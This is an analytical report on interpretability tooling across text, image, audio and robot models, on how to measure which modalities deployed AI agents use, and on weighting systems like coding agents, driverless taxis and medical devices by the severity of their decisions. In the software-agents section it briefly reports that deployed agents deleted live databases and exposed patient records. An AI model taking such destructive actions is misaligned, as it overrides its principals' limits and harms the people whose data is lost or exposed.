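Activation patching requires access to a model's activations partway through a run. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains that standard machine learning software makes this awkward because developers usually optimise it for training models. For GPT-2 and similar models, TransformerLens provides "hooks", points in the calculation where a researcher's own code can read, change or remove an activation. Someone who has located where GPT-2 handles landmarks can then reuse most of the code to study how it handles dates, with different input sentences.

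Suppose a student has ten weeks for a study. Writing and checking the code to access a new kind of model takes six weeks, and the experiments take four. Once someone publishes that code for text models, a second text study takes only four weeks, while the first image study still takes ten. A student who finds images somewhat more interesting may reasonably choose text anyway, and may then publish something that makes a third text study even faster. Text tools developed in roughly this way. SAELens helps researchers train sparse autoencoders, and Gemma Scope provides already trained ones for Google's Gemma 2 models.

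The mechanism is well documented, but the size of its effect isn't. It also can't explain why the shift to language began, because TransformerLens appeared later. Small open models can't account for much of the difference either, because vision has them too. For example, Joseph experimented on a version of CLIP whose image encoder has about 40 million weights, roughly a third as many as the smallest GPT-2.

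Dumas (2025) identifies two drawbacks of TransformerLens. Someone must adapt it by hand to each new model architecture, and the adapted version can give slightly different numbers from the original model. Dumas's alternative, *nnterp*, wraps the original code in a common interface and includes tests that researchers can run on their own models. It should make work on unfamiliar transformers easier, but text researchers benefit from it too, so it does not necessarily narrow the gap between modalities.

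### Tools for images, sound and robots

The text tools were also useful outside text. Vision transformers are similar enough to language models that Joseph and the other Prisma developers could adapt TransformerLens instead of starting again. Prisma later added support for training sparse autoencoders on vision models. The CVPR organisers planned a practical workshop tutorial on tools and standard programming techniques, which would help researchers learn the skills for this work.

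Interpretability research on audio models started later. In *AudioSAE* (2026), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. They knew of only isolated earlier attempts, in music models and in informal analyses of Whisper. They released the autoencoders and the code, so others can study features in those two models without first training their own autoencoders.

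*Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio-language models use tone and rhythm of speech, borrowed a sparse autoencoder design and an attribution method from work on text-only models, so the researchers didn't have to invent their own. But the failure they were investigating has no equivalent in text, and their experiment had more parts than a typical text study because they had to follow the signal through the audio encoder, the language model and the final decision together.

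Work on robot models has picked up quickly. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) builds on language model research, including studies of sparse autoencoders and of how layers build up a prediction. By May 2026, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) could cite at least five studies of the internals of such models, one of which had appeared at the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025. Researchers now also have a shared tool, Grant's Action Atlas.

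The software gap has therefore narrowed, most clearly for images and more recently for audio and robots. This is a judgement based on what people have released. A proper measurement would time similar studies in different modalities and account for data as well as code. Joseph considered data the main bottleneck for video. To find out how a model represents object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight, a researcher needs videos labelled for it, and few datasets have labels that detailed.

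## Measuring which modalities software agents use

Comparing research with deployment also requires counting the modalities that deployed agents use, but "use" can mean that an agent accepts a modality, receives it in practice, or makes decisions that depend on it. Suppose an agent that approves expense claims can read photographs of receipts, so its maker lists images as a supported input. Most staff forward emailed receipts, and only one claim in ten includes a photograph. In most of those claims, the employee has also typed in the amount, and the agent would have approved the same sum if the photograph had been blank.

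Measuring which modalities an agent receives takes more work than measuring which it accepts, and measuring which its decisions depend on takes the most. A developer can state what an agent accepts. Finding out what it receives requires going through its logs, and finding out what its decisions depend on requires running it again with an input missing or altered. Most of the available data are about what agents accept, or about which tools people have installed. An agent can't receive a modality it doesn't accept, or depend on one it doesn't receive, so the share of agents that accept images is an upper limit on the share that depend on them.

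### What developers report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. In the survey, 86 responses were about agents in production or in a pilot, and 93% of those agents accepted natural language.

That percentage represents 27 of 29 systems. The sample is small because the question about modalities was in an optional second part of the survey. It also wasn't random, since Pan and colleagues recruited through agent conferences, online courses and professional networks. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 98%.

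The survey also asked which modalities each system "will or should" process in future. The largest increases were all in non-text data, and Pan and colleagues report strong interest in images, video, scientific data and sequences that vary over space and time. But text could hardly increase, because 27 of the 29 systems already accepted it. The question's wording also mixes firm plans with wishes. The answers date from the second half of 2025, and some developers may have added images or dropped the idea since then.

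The options did not include audio. They were natural language text, tables, machine-generated text such as logs, code, images, videos, image sequences with extra channels, and other scientific data. Pan and colleagues describe the 93% as agents that take "text or speech", so the figure doesn't distinguish voice agents from text chatbots.

Respondents could select several modalities, so 93% isn't text's share of use either. If every agent accepted both text and images, both would score 100%, even if images made up a thousandth of what the agents received. On another question, which came slightly closer to what agents receive, about 90% of systems took in information from databases or other systems, and 66% took direct user input in real time. Much of what these agents read therefore comes from a company's records rather than from a person typing. Those records are probably mostly text and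 tables, but a database can also hold scanned forms.

The *2025 AI Agent Index* gives a different view because Staufer and colleagues chose prominent products instead of asking developers to volunteer. They sorted their 30 agents by how people mainly operate them, which gave 12 chat applications, 13 enterprise platforms and five browser agents. The browser group also includes agents that run directly on a phone or desktop.

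Seven of the 30 agents advertise operating browsers or other graphical interfaces, including some in the chat group, such as ChatGPT Agent, which works in a virtual browser. The share of agents that work from what is on a screen could therefore be higher than one in six, although a browser agent may read a page's underlying text without ever looking at a picture of it. The index also counts each product once, however many people use it, and its exclusion of code-only tools probably makes agents as a whole look less text-based than they are.

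### What people install

The largest count covers tools rather than agents. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A developer packages one or more tools in a program called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can call them. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and classified the tools with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

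One classification grouped tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. At first the growth came mostly from tools for specific programs. Later, general computer-use tools, which control a mouse, a browser or another graphical interface, had the most downloads.

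Stein also separated tools that work in a restricted environment, such as one company's database, from tools that give access to an unrestricted one, such as the web. Unrestricted tools made up 14% of tools but 45% of downloads. Developers have published thousands of connectors for particular services, but people often install more general tools.

Neither classification is based on modality. Unrestricted tools include browser control, which may involve screenshots, but also tools that run any code the model writes, which need only text. Restricted tools can return images, and some of the medical ones do. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of screenshot use. The labels are also rough, since human validators agreed with Claude on this distinction only 72% of the time.

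Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Stein's figures count installations from NPM and PyPI, the standard registries for JavaScript and Python packages. They can overstate use, because a programmer who installs the same browser server on a new virtual machine every morning adds a download each day, even if the agent never opens a page. They can also understate it, because a company that connects its agent to a remotely hosted server adds no downloads, however many calls the agent makes. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers could be matched to download figures.

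Stein converts server downloads into tool downloads by assuming that each installation uses every tool on the server once. Suppose a browser server has 20 tools, a calendar server has two, and one person installs each. This method assigns the browser tools 20 of the 22 uses, or 91%, regardless of how much anyone uses either server. A trend towards servers with many action tools would therefore raise the action share even if agents' behaviour stayed the same.

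Stein says that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, and checked it against Smithery, a registry that records uses as well as listings. Computing tools accounted for 90% of server downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, so the download data is biased towards programmers, though not enormously in this comparison.

Download counts may also make screen-based agents look rarer than they are, because they miss some downloads in China. About half of the downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States and only 5% from China, where developers often get software through other channels. Staufer and colleagues found that the Chinese agents in their index were more often designed to operate phones and computers, though this might not be true of Chinese agents generally.

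Despite these problems, the growth in computer-use tools is probably real. Total server downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, while unrestricted tools rose from 41% to 50% of the total. Far more developers were at least experimenting with agents that operate a browser or a whole computer.

### What agents do once installed

AI companies' logs record actual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Nearly half were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for only a few per cent.

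This is much better evidence of activity than an installation count, but Claude labelled the calls by field of work, not by modality. Software engineering is mostly text, since the agent reads code, error messages and command output, but an agent building a web page may take a screenshot to check the layout. If every software call involved only text, images could have played a part in anywhere from almost none to about half of all calls.

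Use of coding agents has also kept growing. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Text's share of agent use could therefore rise even while agents take more screenshots. Whether it has risen depends on whether use of coding agents grew faster than use of agents that rely on screenshots, and these data cover only coding agents.

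The results depend heavily on what is counted. Stein compiled the share of activity related to computing and mathematical occupations on several platforms, and some of these figures appear below. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models, and Comet is a browser agent made by Perplexity.

| What is counted | Period | Computing and mathematical share |
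|---|---|---|
| MCP tools published | Nov 2024 to Feb 2026 | 66% |
| MCP downloads | Nov 2024 to Feb 2026 | 92% |
| OpenRouter tokens | May to Nov 2025 | 58% |
| Claude API use | Nov 2025 | 52% |
| Comet queries | Jul to Oct 2025 | 30% |

The spread comes partly from differences in units and partly from differences in users. People who download packages from a programmers' registry are mostly programmers, while people who use a browser agent are often shopping or doing research. The OpenRouter and Claude figures also include a lot of use that doesn't involve agents. On OpenRouter, tool calling had reached only about 15% of tokens by late 2025. An estimate of text's share of software agent use would be very different if it were based on MCP downloads rather than Comet.

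### Screenshots, page text and phone calls

The documentation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools shows that browser agents can work from screenshots, page text or both. An agent may also switch between the two during a task, for instance reading the page's text until it reaches a map or chart, then taking a screenshot.

In a hypothetical booking task with 12 steps, an agent reads a 5,000-token text outline of the page at every step and takes a 1,500-token screenshot at three of them. Images are involved in 100% of tasks and 25% of steps, and they make up 7% of the page data measured in tokens (4,500 out of 64,500). A company could accurately publish any of these percentages as the share of its agent's work that involves images.

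Steps seem the best unit for measuring which modalities an agent uses, because each step ends in a decision that a researcher might want to explain, such as why the agent clicked one flight and not another. Counting tokens gives too much weight to long pages, most of which may be irrelevant, and counting whole tasks hides how rarely the agent uses an image. A company that already samples its agents' tool calls could record whether the model had a new screenshot, new page text or both at each call. It would also have to record which older screenshots are still in the conversation, because the model can still use them.

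For voice agents, the interviews by Pan and colleagues are more informative than their survey. Two of the 20 teams interviewed had built agents that talk to people at conversational speed. Both teams combined text-to-speech software with a language model. This suggests the chained design, in which the model that makes the decisions reads a transcript. The hardest part of deployment for these teams was responding quickly enough.

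The researchers deliberately looked for varied applications, so two out of 20 doesn't mean that a tenth of agents use voice. Counts of automated phone calls would set an upper limit on how often agents decide from sound, just as counts of browser agents do for pictures. A million calls would involve a million uses of speech recognition, but if they all went through a chained system, the model making decisions about refunds or appointments would never receive the caller's voice.

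### Dividing the credit between text and image

A researcher can test which inputs matter to an agent by hiding some and measuring how well it does without them. Even a perfect log of inputs wouldn't show this. Suppose an agent that fills in web forms always gets the user's instruction and can also get the page's text, a screenshot or both. In an invented test, it succeeds on 10% of forms with neither, 60% with the text alone, 30% with the screenshot alone and 90% with both.

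How much of the improvement from 10% to 90% is due to the text? If the researcher adds the text first, it brings a gain of 50 points. If the screenshot is already there, adding the text brings 60. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average over every order in which the inputs could be added. In general, for n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [r(P ∪ {i}) − r(P)],

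where the sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and r is the success rate with only those inputs. With two inputs there are only two orders, so

text = ½[(60 − 10) + (90 − 30)] = 55 points

image = ½[(30 − 10) + (90 − 60)] = 25 points.

The two values add up to 80 points, exactly the improvement to be explained. As shares, text gets 69% and the image 31%.

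Hiding one input at a time from the full agent gives losses that add up to more than the total improvement. Hiding the text lowers the score by 60 points and hiding the screenshot lowers it by 30, a total of 90, but the two inputs together improve the score by only 80. The extra 10 points are the amount by which the gain from both inputs exceeds the sum of their separate gains. This method counts those 10 points once for each input, while the Shapley value assigns five to each.

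Shapley values can still mislead when two inputs contain the same information, as a page's text and a screenshot of it often do. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of forms with the text alone, the screenshot alone or both, and on 10% with neither. Each input gets 35 points, which correctly reflects that either is enough but doesn't show which one the agent relies on when it has both. The agent might be ignoring the screenshot completely. A researcher could test this by making the two inputs disagree, for instance by swapping the labels of two buttons in the text but not in the screenshot, and seeing which button the agent clicks.

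Counting the user's instruction as part of the text causes a different problem. An agent that works only from screenshots needs the instruction to know what to do and the screenshot to find the button. If it succeeds on 90% of tasks with both and on none with only one, text and image each get 45 points, however hard the visual part of the task is. The form-filling example therefore holds the instruction fixed and varies only the information about the page.

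### What happens when researchers hide the video

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, applied Shapley values to six vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, treating each video frame and each word as a separate input. They hid frames by turning them black and words by replacing them with blank space. With up to 180 frames, there were too many combinations to test them all, so they estimated the values from 5,000.

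Instead of the success rate, they measured the score that the model gave to the correct answer. They then added up the sizes of the values for the video, the question and the answer options, ignoring plus and minus signs. For the video,

video's contribution = Σ|φ| over the frames / Σ|φ| over all inputs.

Frames that push the model towards or away from the right answer by the same amount therefore count equally.

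The table shows their results on 50 EgoSchema questions about first-person videos. Each question was meant to require watching the whole video, and guessing would get 20% right.

| Model | Frames | Video's contribution | Accuracy | Accuracy with video hidden | Accuracy with question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 36% | 22% | 42% |
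| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 56% | 38% | 58% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 72% | 46% | 76% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 48% | 38% | 42% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 70% | 44% | 64% |

Text dominates in every row. Pollard and Wray treat the question and the answer options as separate modalities, so they would call a one-third contribution from the video balanced. Under the definition used so far, both are text, so an even split would be 50%, and every model is even further from that. The pattern extended beyond EgoSchema to HD-EPIC, a set of kitchen videos, where the video's contribution ranged from 9% to 36%.

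Four of the six models did slightly better without the question. Each question is worth two percentage points, so these gains amount to one to three questions and may be chance. Still, removing the question should have lowered accuracy sharply. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models were often matching the video to the most suitable answer option, whatever the question was. Hiding the options reduced accuracy far more, with LLaVA-Video falling from 72% to 14%.

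The two ways of measuring dependence give different estimates of how much the video matters. The video's contribution is 15% for LLaVA-Video, but hiding the video lowered the model's accuracy by 26 points, half of its 52-point lead over guessing. The contribution figure is low partly because the answer options have a large effect on the scores. The model needs the options to choose an answer, but they aren't evidence about what happened in the video. The 15% therefore doesn't mean that the video hardly affected which answers the model got right.

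Pollard and Wray also calculated an average contribution per frame and per word, so that a modality wouldn't score highly just by having many parts. On this measure, the video's share for LongVA, which received 128 frames, was only 7%. But neighbouring frames look much alike, so any one of them adds little once the model has the others. Screenshots that an agent takes every second would probably score low for the same reason, even if the agent couldn't do its job without them.

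Some of the reliance on text comes from the tests. Pollard and Wray cite Park and co-authors (2025), who found that 90% to 95% of the video questions they examined needed only one modality or could be answered from any of them. A model that ignores the video on such a question isn't necessarily bad at using video. When Pollard and Wray gave the same models more wrong answers to choose from, the video and the question contributed more and the answer options contributed less.

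That makes it risky to apply these percentages to agents. An agent asked to cancel a subscription isn't given five possible clicks, one of them correct, and the position of the button may appear only in the screenshot. The newest of the six models dates from 2025, and none of them was operating a computer. Another study that Pollard and Wray cite may be more relevant. Deng and co-authors (2025) gave vision-language models contradictory text and images and found a "blind faith" in the text. A browser agent with the same tendency could receive a screenshot at every step and still follow the page's text when the two disagreed.

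## Weighing deployed systems by the consequences of their decisions

Counts of agent activity give every decision the same weight, whether or not it can be reversed. A coding agent may edit a million files, but a programmer usually learns of a wrong edit from a failed test and restores the earlier version, while a self-driving car can't undo a turn into the path of a cyclist.

Volume is hard to compare across such different systems. The Anthropic study sampled about a million tool calls, but driving doesn't divide into calls. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from California's regulator showing that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gave 4.08 million rides and drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026. If the cars averaged 20 miles per hour and adjusted their steering ten times a second, they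 also made about 60 billion steering decisions. Driving is therefore about four times larger than the tool-call sample if counted in rides, and about 60,000 times larger if counted in steering decisions.

### Putting a weight on a decision

A better comparison would weight each kind of decision by the harm it can be expected to cause:

H = n · e · (1 − c) · (1 − r) · k · s

Here n is the number of decisions and e is the share that are wrong. Human review catches a share c of the errors in time, and someone can undo a share r of the rest. Each remaining error affects k people, with severity s for each.

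Suppose an agent makes a million file edits and 2% are wrong. Programmers catch 90% of those 20,000 errors and can undo 95% of the remaining 2,000, which leaves 100. If each wastes an hour of one person's time, the total harm is 100 hours. A single wrong turn that kills someone with 40 years left to live takes away about 350,000 hours of life, or 3,500 times as much.

The formula uses averages, which can hide the worst cases. If one of the 100 leftover errors deletes a hospital's appointment records, it may do many times more harm than the other 99 combined. The terms also depend on each other. Reviewers tend to miss errors that look plausible, and those may be more serious than the ones they catch. When thousands of agents or cars run the same model, one flaw can produce the same error in all of them at once, which a count of people affected per decision doesn't capture.

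Recorded harm avoids some of this guesswork because it is based on what happened. But it leaves out unreported harm and can understate how much a decision matters. A surgeon who rarely makes mistakes still makes consequential decisions, and patients want to know the reasons for them. Severity therefore seems the better guide to which decisions need explaining, with recorded harm as a check on whether the feared errors occur.

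### Software agents

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, 73% had a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

Claude made these judgements because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the customers' data. It looked at each call in context, including the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. When the researchers checked its work on data they could read, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none. For example, a transcript can include a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, the estimates could also be too low, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work later,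 where Claude can't see it.

The percentages don't show how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls (0.8%) had no human involved, which could be none or all of them. If human involvement was equally common among reversible and irreversible calls, about 2,200 irreversible calls had none. The true figure could be higher, because people seem to supervise hard tasks less closely. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

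Irreversible actions aren't necessarily severe. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is often harmless. Retrieving a patient's medical records changes nothing in the database, but if the agent shows them to the wrong person, nobody can undo the disclosure.

Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8, and retrieving patient records averaged 4.4. Trading cryptocurrency for profit without supervision averaged 2.2, compared with 1.7 for sending meeting reminders. That seems low for trades with real money. However, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real and believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests, so the scores are more useful for ranking actions than for estimating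 harm.

Stein weighted tools by occupation instead. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, includes a survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100. Stein matched each tool to an occupation and called the tool low-stakes if the occupation's score was under 50, medium-stakes from 50 to 75, and high-stakes above 75.

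Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Among high-stakes occupations, finance had by far the most action tools. The number of MCP servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Other high-stakes servers handled medication management, tax filing, drone navigation and legal documents.

Scoring a tool by its occupation can overstate the tool's own stakes. Stein found that tools in high-stakes occupations typically supported lower-stakes tasks. Medical tools could process images, for example, but couldn't authorise prescriptions. It also seems possible to understate the stakes, since Stein's examples of low-stakes actions include grading students in bulk, which could matter a great deal to a student who needs the grade. The survey relies on workers' ratings of their own jobs, and it combines harm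 to other people with harm to the employer's reputation. Stein calls the absolute values "meaningless and imprecise", so the thresholds at 50 and 75 are best read as rough groupings.

Neither study divides its risk measure by modality. Actions on screens may carry a disproportionate share of the risk, since a click in a browser can buy something or close an account. Stein found that 94% of downloads of servers for unrestricted environments involved tools that could act, while tools that only read data mostly worked in restricted environments. But agents that work entirely in text have already caused serious harm. Stein cites cases in which deployed agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

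### Driverless taxis and driver assistance

A driverless taxi is an agent under the broad definition used here. It uses cameras, laser scanners and radar to decide what to do, and acts by steering, braking and accelerating.

Waymo reports that its cars drove over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 such crashes for Waymo's cars, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the estimated reduction was 95%.

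These are Waymo's own figures, though the research behind an earlier version has passed peer review and federal authorities also receive the crash data (Quartz, 2026). The cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison, since at the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three in 270 million.

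The cars' decisions matter even when the injury rate is low, because each mile includes moments when a mistake could kill someone. The cars will also drive many more miles as the fleet grows. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026.

People review these cars only occasionally. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, about four per 100 rides or one every 206 miles. Between those stops, nobody approves the car's manoeuvres, and remote staff probably couldn't help if a child ran into the road. Rides are also a poor measure of exposure, because 48% of the miles had no passenger aboard and an empty car is just as dangerous to a pedestrian.

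Crash counts alone don't show how serious a collision was or which vehicle hit the other. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, or six per million miles, but the state counts any contact, however minor. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 US crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been in control within the previous 30 seconds. In about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was stopped. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hit the automated one.

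Most of these crashes therefore don't appear to result from a bad decision by the automated car in the final seconds. Some may still have resulted from an earlier bad decision, since a car that stops in an odd place is easier to hit. Explaining those crashes would require asking why the car stopped, which a count of who hit whom doesn't cover. Vehicles without a safety driver accounted for 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025.

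Driver assistance systems that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, calls Level 2 control both speed and steering, but the driver must stay fully engaged. These systems rely mainly on cameras, often with radar. Human review is continuous in principle, but it depends on drivers paying attention when they seldom need to intervene.

The official crash counts for automated driving and driver assistance aren't comparable. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), companies must report crashes for both if someone dies or goes to hospital, if the vehicle hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deploys. For automated driving, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle is towed, and many that only damage property. If a driverless taxi reverses into a post and does $2,000 of damage, its operator has to report it, but the same accident under driver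 assistance would not normally have to be reported. NHTSA also notes on its crash data page that companies sometimes confused the two systems in earlier reports.

The order collects data on crashes but not on miles driven, so its reports alone can't provide a crash rate for driver assistance. IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, calls it the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

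### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 in September 2026, 163 more than a year earlier. The table gives his totals by specialty, with an example device for each from FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

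| Specialty | Devices | Share | Example | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76% | Saige-Dx | Mammograms |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 10% | Tempus ECG-Low EF | Electrical signals from the heart |
| Neurology | 76 | 5% | autoSCORE | Electrical signals from the brain |
| Anesthesiology | 30 | 2% | Tyto Insights for Rhonchi Detection | Lung sounds |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 27 | 2% | SKOUT | Colonoscopy video |
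| Hematology | 22 | 1% | Scopio X100 | Microscope images of blood |
| Others | 75 | 5% | CHLOE BLAST | Images of embryos |

Images are clearly the most common input, but a device's specialty is only a rough guide to its modality. Several cardiovascular devices analyse ultrasound or CT scans, so the share of devices that use images is probably higher than radiology's 76%. The FDA also says its list isn't comprehensive, because it identifies devices mainly by searching for AI terms in their public summaries.

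The number of devices is also a poor measure of how many patients they affect or how serious their decisions are. The radiology devices include scanners that use AI to produce clearer pictures, programs that move urgent scans up the queue, and programs that mark possible tumours. An error in ordering the queue may delay treatment, while an error in marking tumours may lead a doctor to overlook a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found few devices in many specialties with a lot of clinical activity. The list may therefore reflect where medical images are plentiful more than where AI could do the most good or harm.

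Few of these devices are agents. They usually give a measurement or a warning to a clinician, who decides what to do. That may be starting to change in Europe. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says that the company Vara received certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast-screening scans without direct review by a radiologist. If the software wrongly calls a scan normal, no radiologist directly reviews the scan to catch the mistake.

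There is little evidence on recorded harm. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on the devices cleared by early December 2025. Lunde found registered prospective trials for only 34 devices, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. The search could have missed studies that didn't identify the device clearly, but it would have to have missed a great many for outcome testing to be common.

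The route to market helps explain the shortage. Mesko found that 1,553 of the devices (96%) were cleared through the 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale, but generally doesn't require a new clinical trial.

Mesko also reports that no device on the list used generative AI or a large language model. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that do. For now, research on image models is much closer to what the listed devices do than research on chatbots is.

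### Robots in factories and warehouses

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024. This figure is a poor guide to AI decisions because many of these robots repeat movements an engineer programmed. A welding arm that follows the same path on every car door, for example, makes no decision that interpretability research could explain. The count does not show how many robots learned models control, and it does not include injury figures for those robots.

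Robots that use learned models are agents in the broad sense, and they typically decide what to do from camera images, sometimes with a written instruction. Workplaces use fences, speed limits and emergency stops to limit the harm these robots can do, but nobody reviews their decisions. An error that is only a nuisance behind a warehouse fence, such as dropping a parcel, could injure someone in a shared kitchen or a hospital ward.

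Sometimes a text model makes the decision to move a robot. Stein's classification of action tools includes robotic arms and laboratory equipment, and the calls about sodium in Anthropic's sample may have controlled equipment like this, if they weren't simulations. An agent could choose which container to move after reading only an inventory, and leave the movement to conventional software. Interpretability research would then need to explain a decision made in text, even though its consequences were physical.

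### Police searches and medical transcripts

Police face recognition systems usually compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and return a list of possible matches. These systems process images, and they aren't agents because an officer decides whether to investigate or arrest anyone. A wrong match can still lead to someone being wrongly detained.

Robert Williams's case shows how the human check can fail. Detroit police arrested him in 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after face recognition matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop's security camera. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of photographs. Her identification looked like independent evidence, but she was comparing the same images as the software. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based solely on face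 recognition results.

There are no national totals for searches or wrongful arrests. Reporters and lawyers have uncovered several wrongful arrests in the United States, but only in cases where someone discovered that police had used the software. A person who pleads guilty without learning about the match would not appear among these cases.

Doctors increasingly use software that records a consultation, transcribes the audio with a speech recogniser, and drafts a note from the transcript with a language model. The doctor is supposed to check the draft. Most of these products would count as agents only if they could also change the patient's record or order a test.

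Speech recognition models sometimes invent text. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found that about 1% of transcriptions by OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because the invented text added violence or a false association, which implies a harmful invention in roughly one recording in 260. The recordings came from research interviews, many with people who had a language disorder, and newer recognisers may do better, so this isn't an estimate for clinics today.

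The doctor's review also depends on whether the recording is kept. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla, whose medical tool was based on Whisper, deleted the original recordings. Without a recording to compare with the note, a doctor can still spot an invented drug a minute after the consultation, but will find it much harder to catch a wrong dose at the end of a long day.

### Loans and insurance

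Some of the most consequential automated decisions are based on tabular data rather than images or language. Lenders have used statistical models on tables for decades to help decide who gets a mortgage and at what interest rate. Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance are classed as high-risk.

One model can score every applicant at a large bank, so a small bias can affect many people. A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but other lenders that rely on the same credit records may reject them for the same reason. The amount of human review also varies, as a bank may approve a credit card automatically but send an unusual mortgage application to an employee.

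Insurance decisions can have serious consequences. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth, a US insurer, of using an algorithm called nH Predict to end payment for elderly patients' care too early. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing their records with those of earlier patients. The company says it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage. Patients can get such a decision reversed on appeal, but someone who leaves a nursing home too soon may be injured before the appeal succeeds.

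Tabular models are also often easier to explain than the others. Many credit scores come from formulas that add points for each item in an application, so a lender can calculate exactly how much a missed payment lowered the score. US law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. High stakes alone therefore don't justify extensive research on the internals of these models, though the reasons are harder to find in larger and more complex ones.

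### The systems compared

Weighting by severity gives images and other sensor data far more importance than counting tool calls does, and it adds tabular data, which surveys of agents mostly overlook. We can't assign these systems percentage weights, because error rates and the share of errors that people catch are missing for nearly all of them. Driverless taxis come closest to a usable estimate of harm, since Waymo publishes miles driven and injury comparisons. In the table, "missing" means that none of the sources named here gives a figure.

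| System | Modality of the decision | Agent? | Scale | Severity and recorded harm | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and office agents | Mostly text | Yes | 998,481 tool calls sampled; total missing | Mostly low; 0.8% of calls irreversible; harm rate missing | In up to 73% of calls, as judged by Claude |
| Browser and computer agents | Screenshots, page text | Yes | Number of actions missing | Unwanted purchases, lost data; harm rate missing | Share missing |
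| Driverless taxis | Cameras, laser scanners, radar | Yes | 4.08 million rides in California in Q3 2026 | Injury or death; about 185 injury crashes in 270 million miles | Remote help about four times per 100 rides |
| Driver assistance | Cameras, often radar | Yes, supervised | Miles missing | Injury or death; crash rate missing | Driver must stay engaged |
| Medical devices | Mostly images | Rarely | 1,614 devices in the US; patients missing | Missed or delayed diagnosis; patient outcomes studied for 3 of 1,357 | Usually a clinician |
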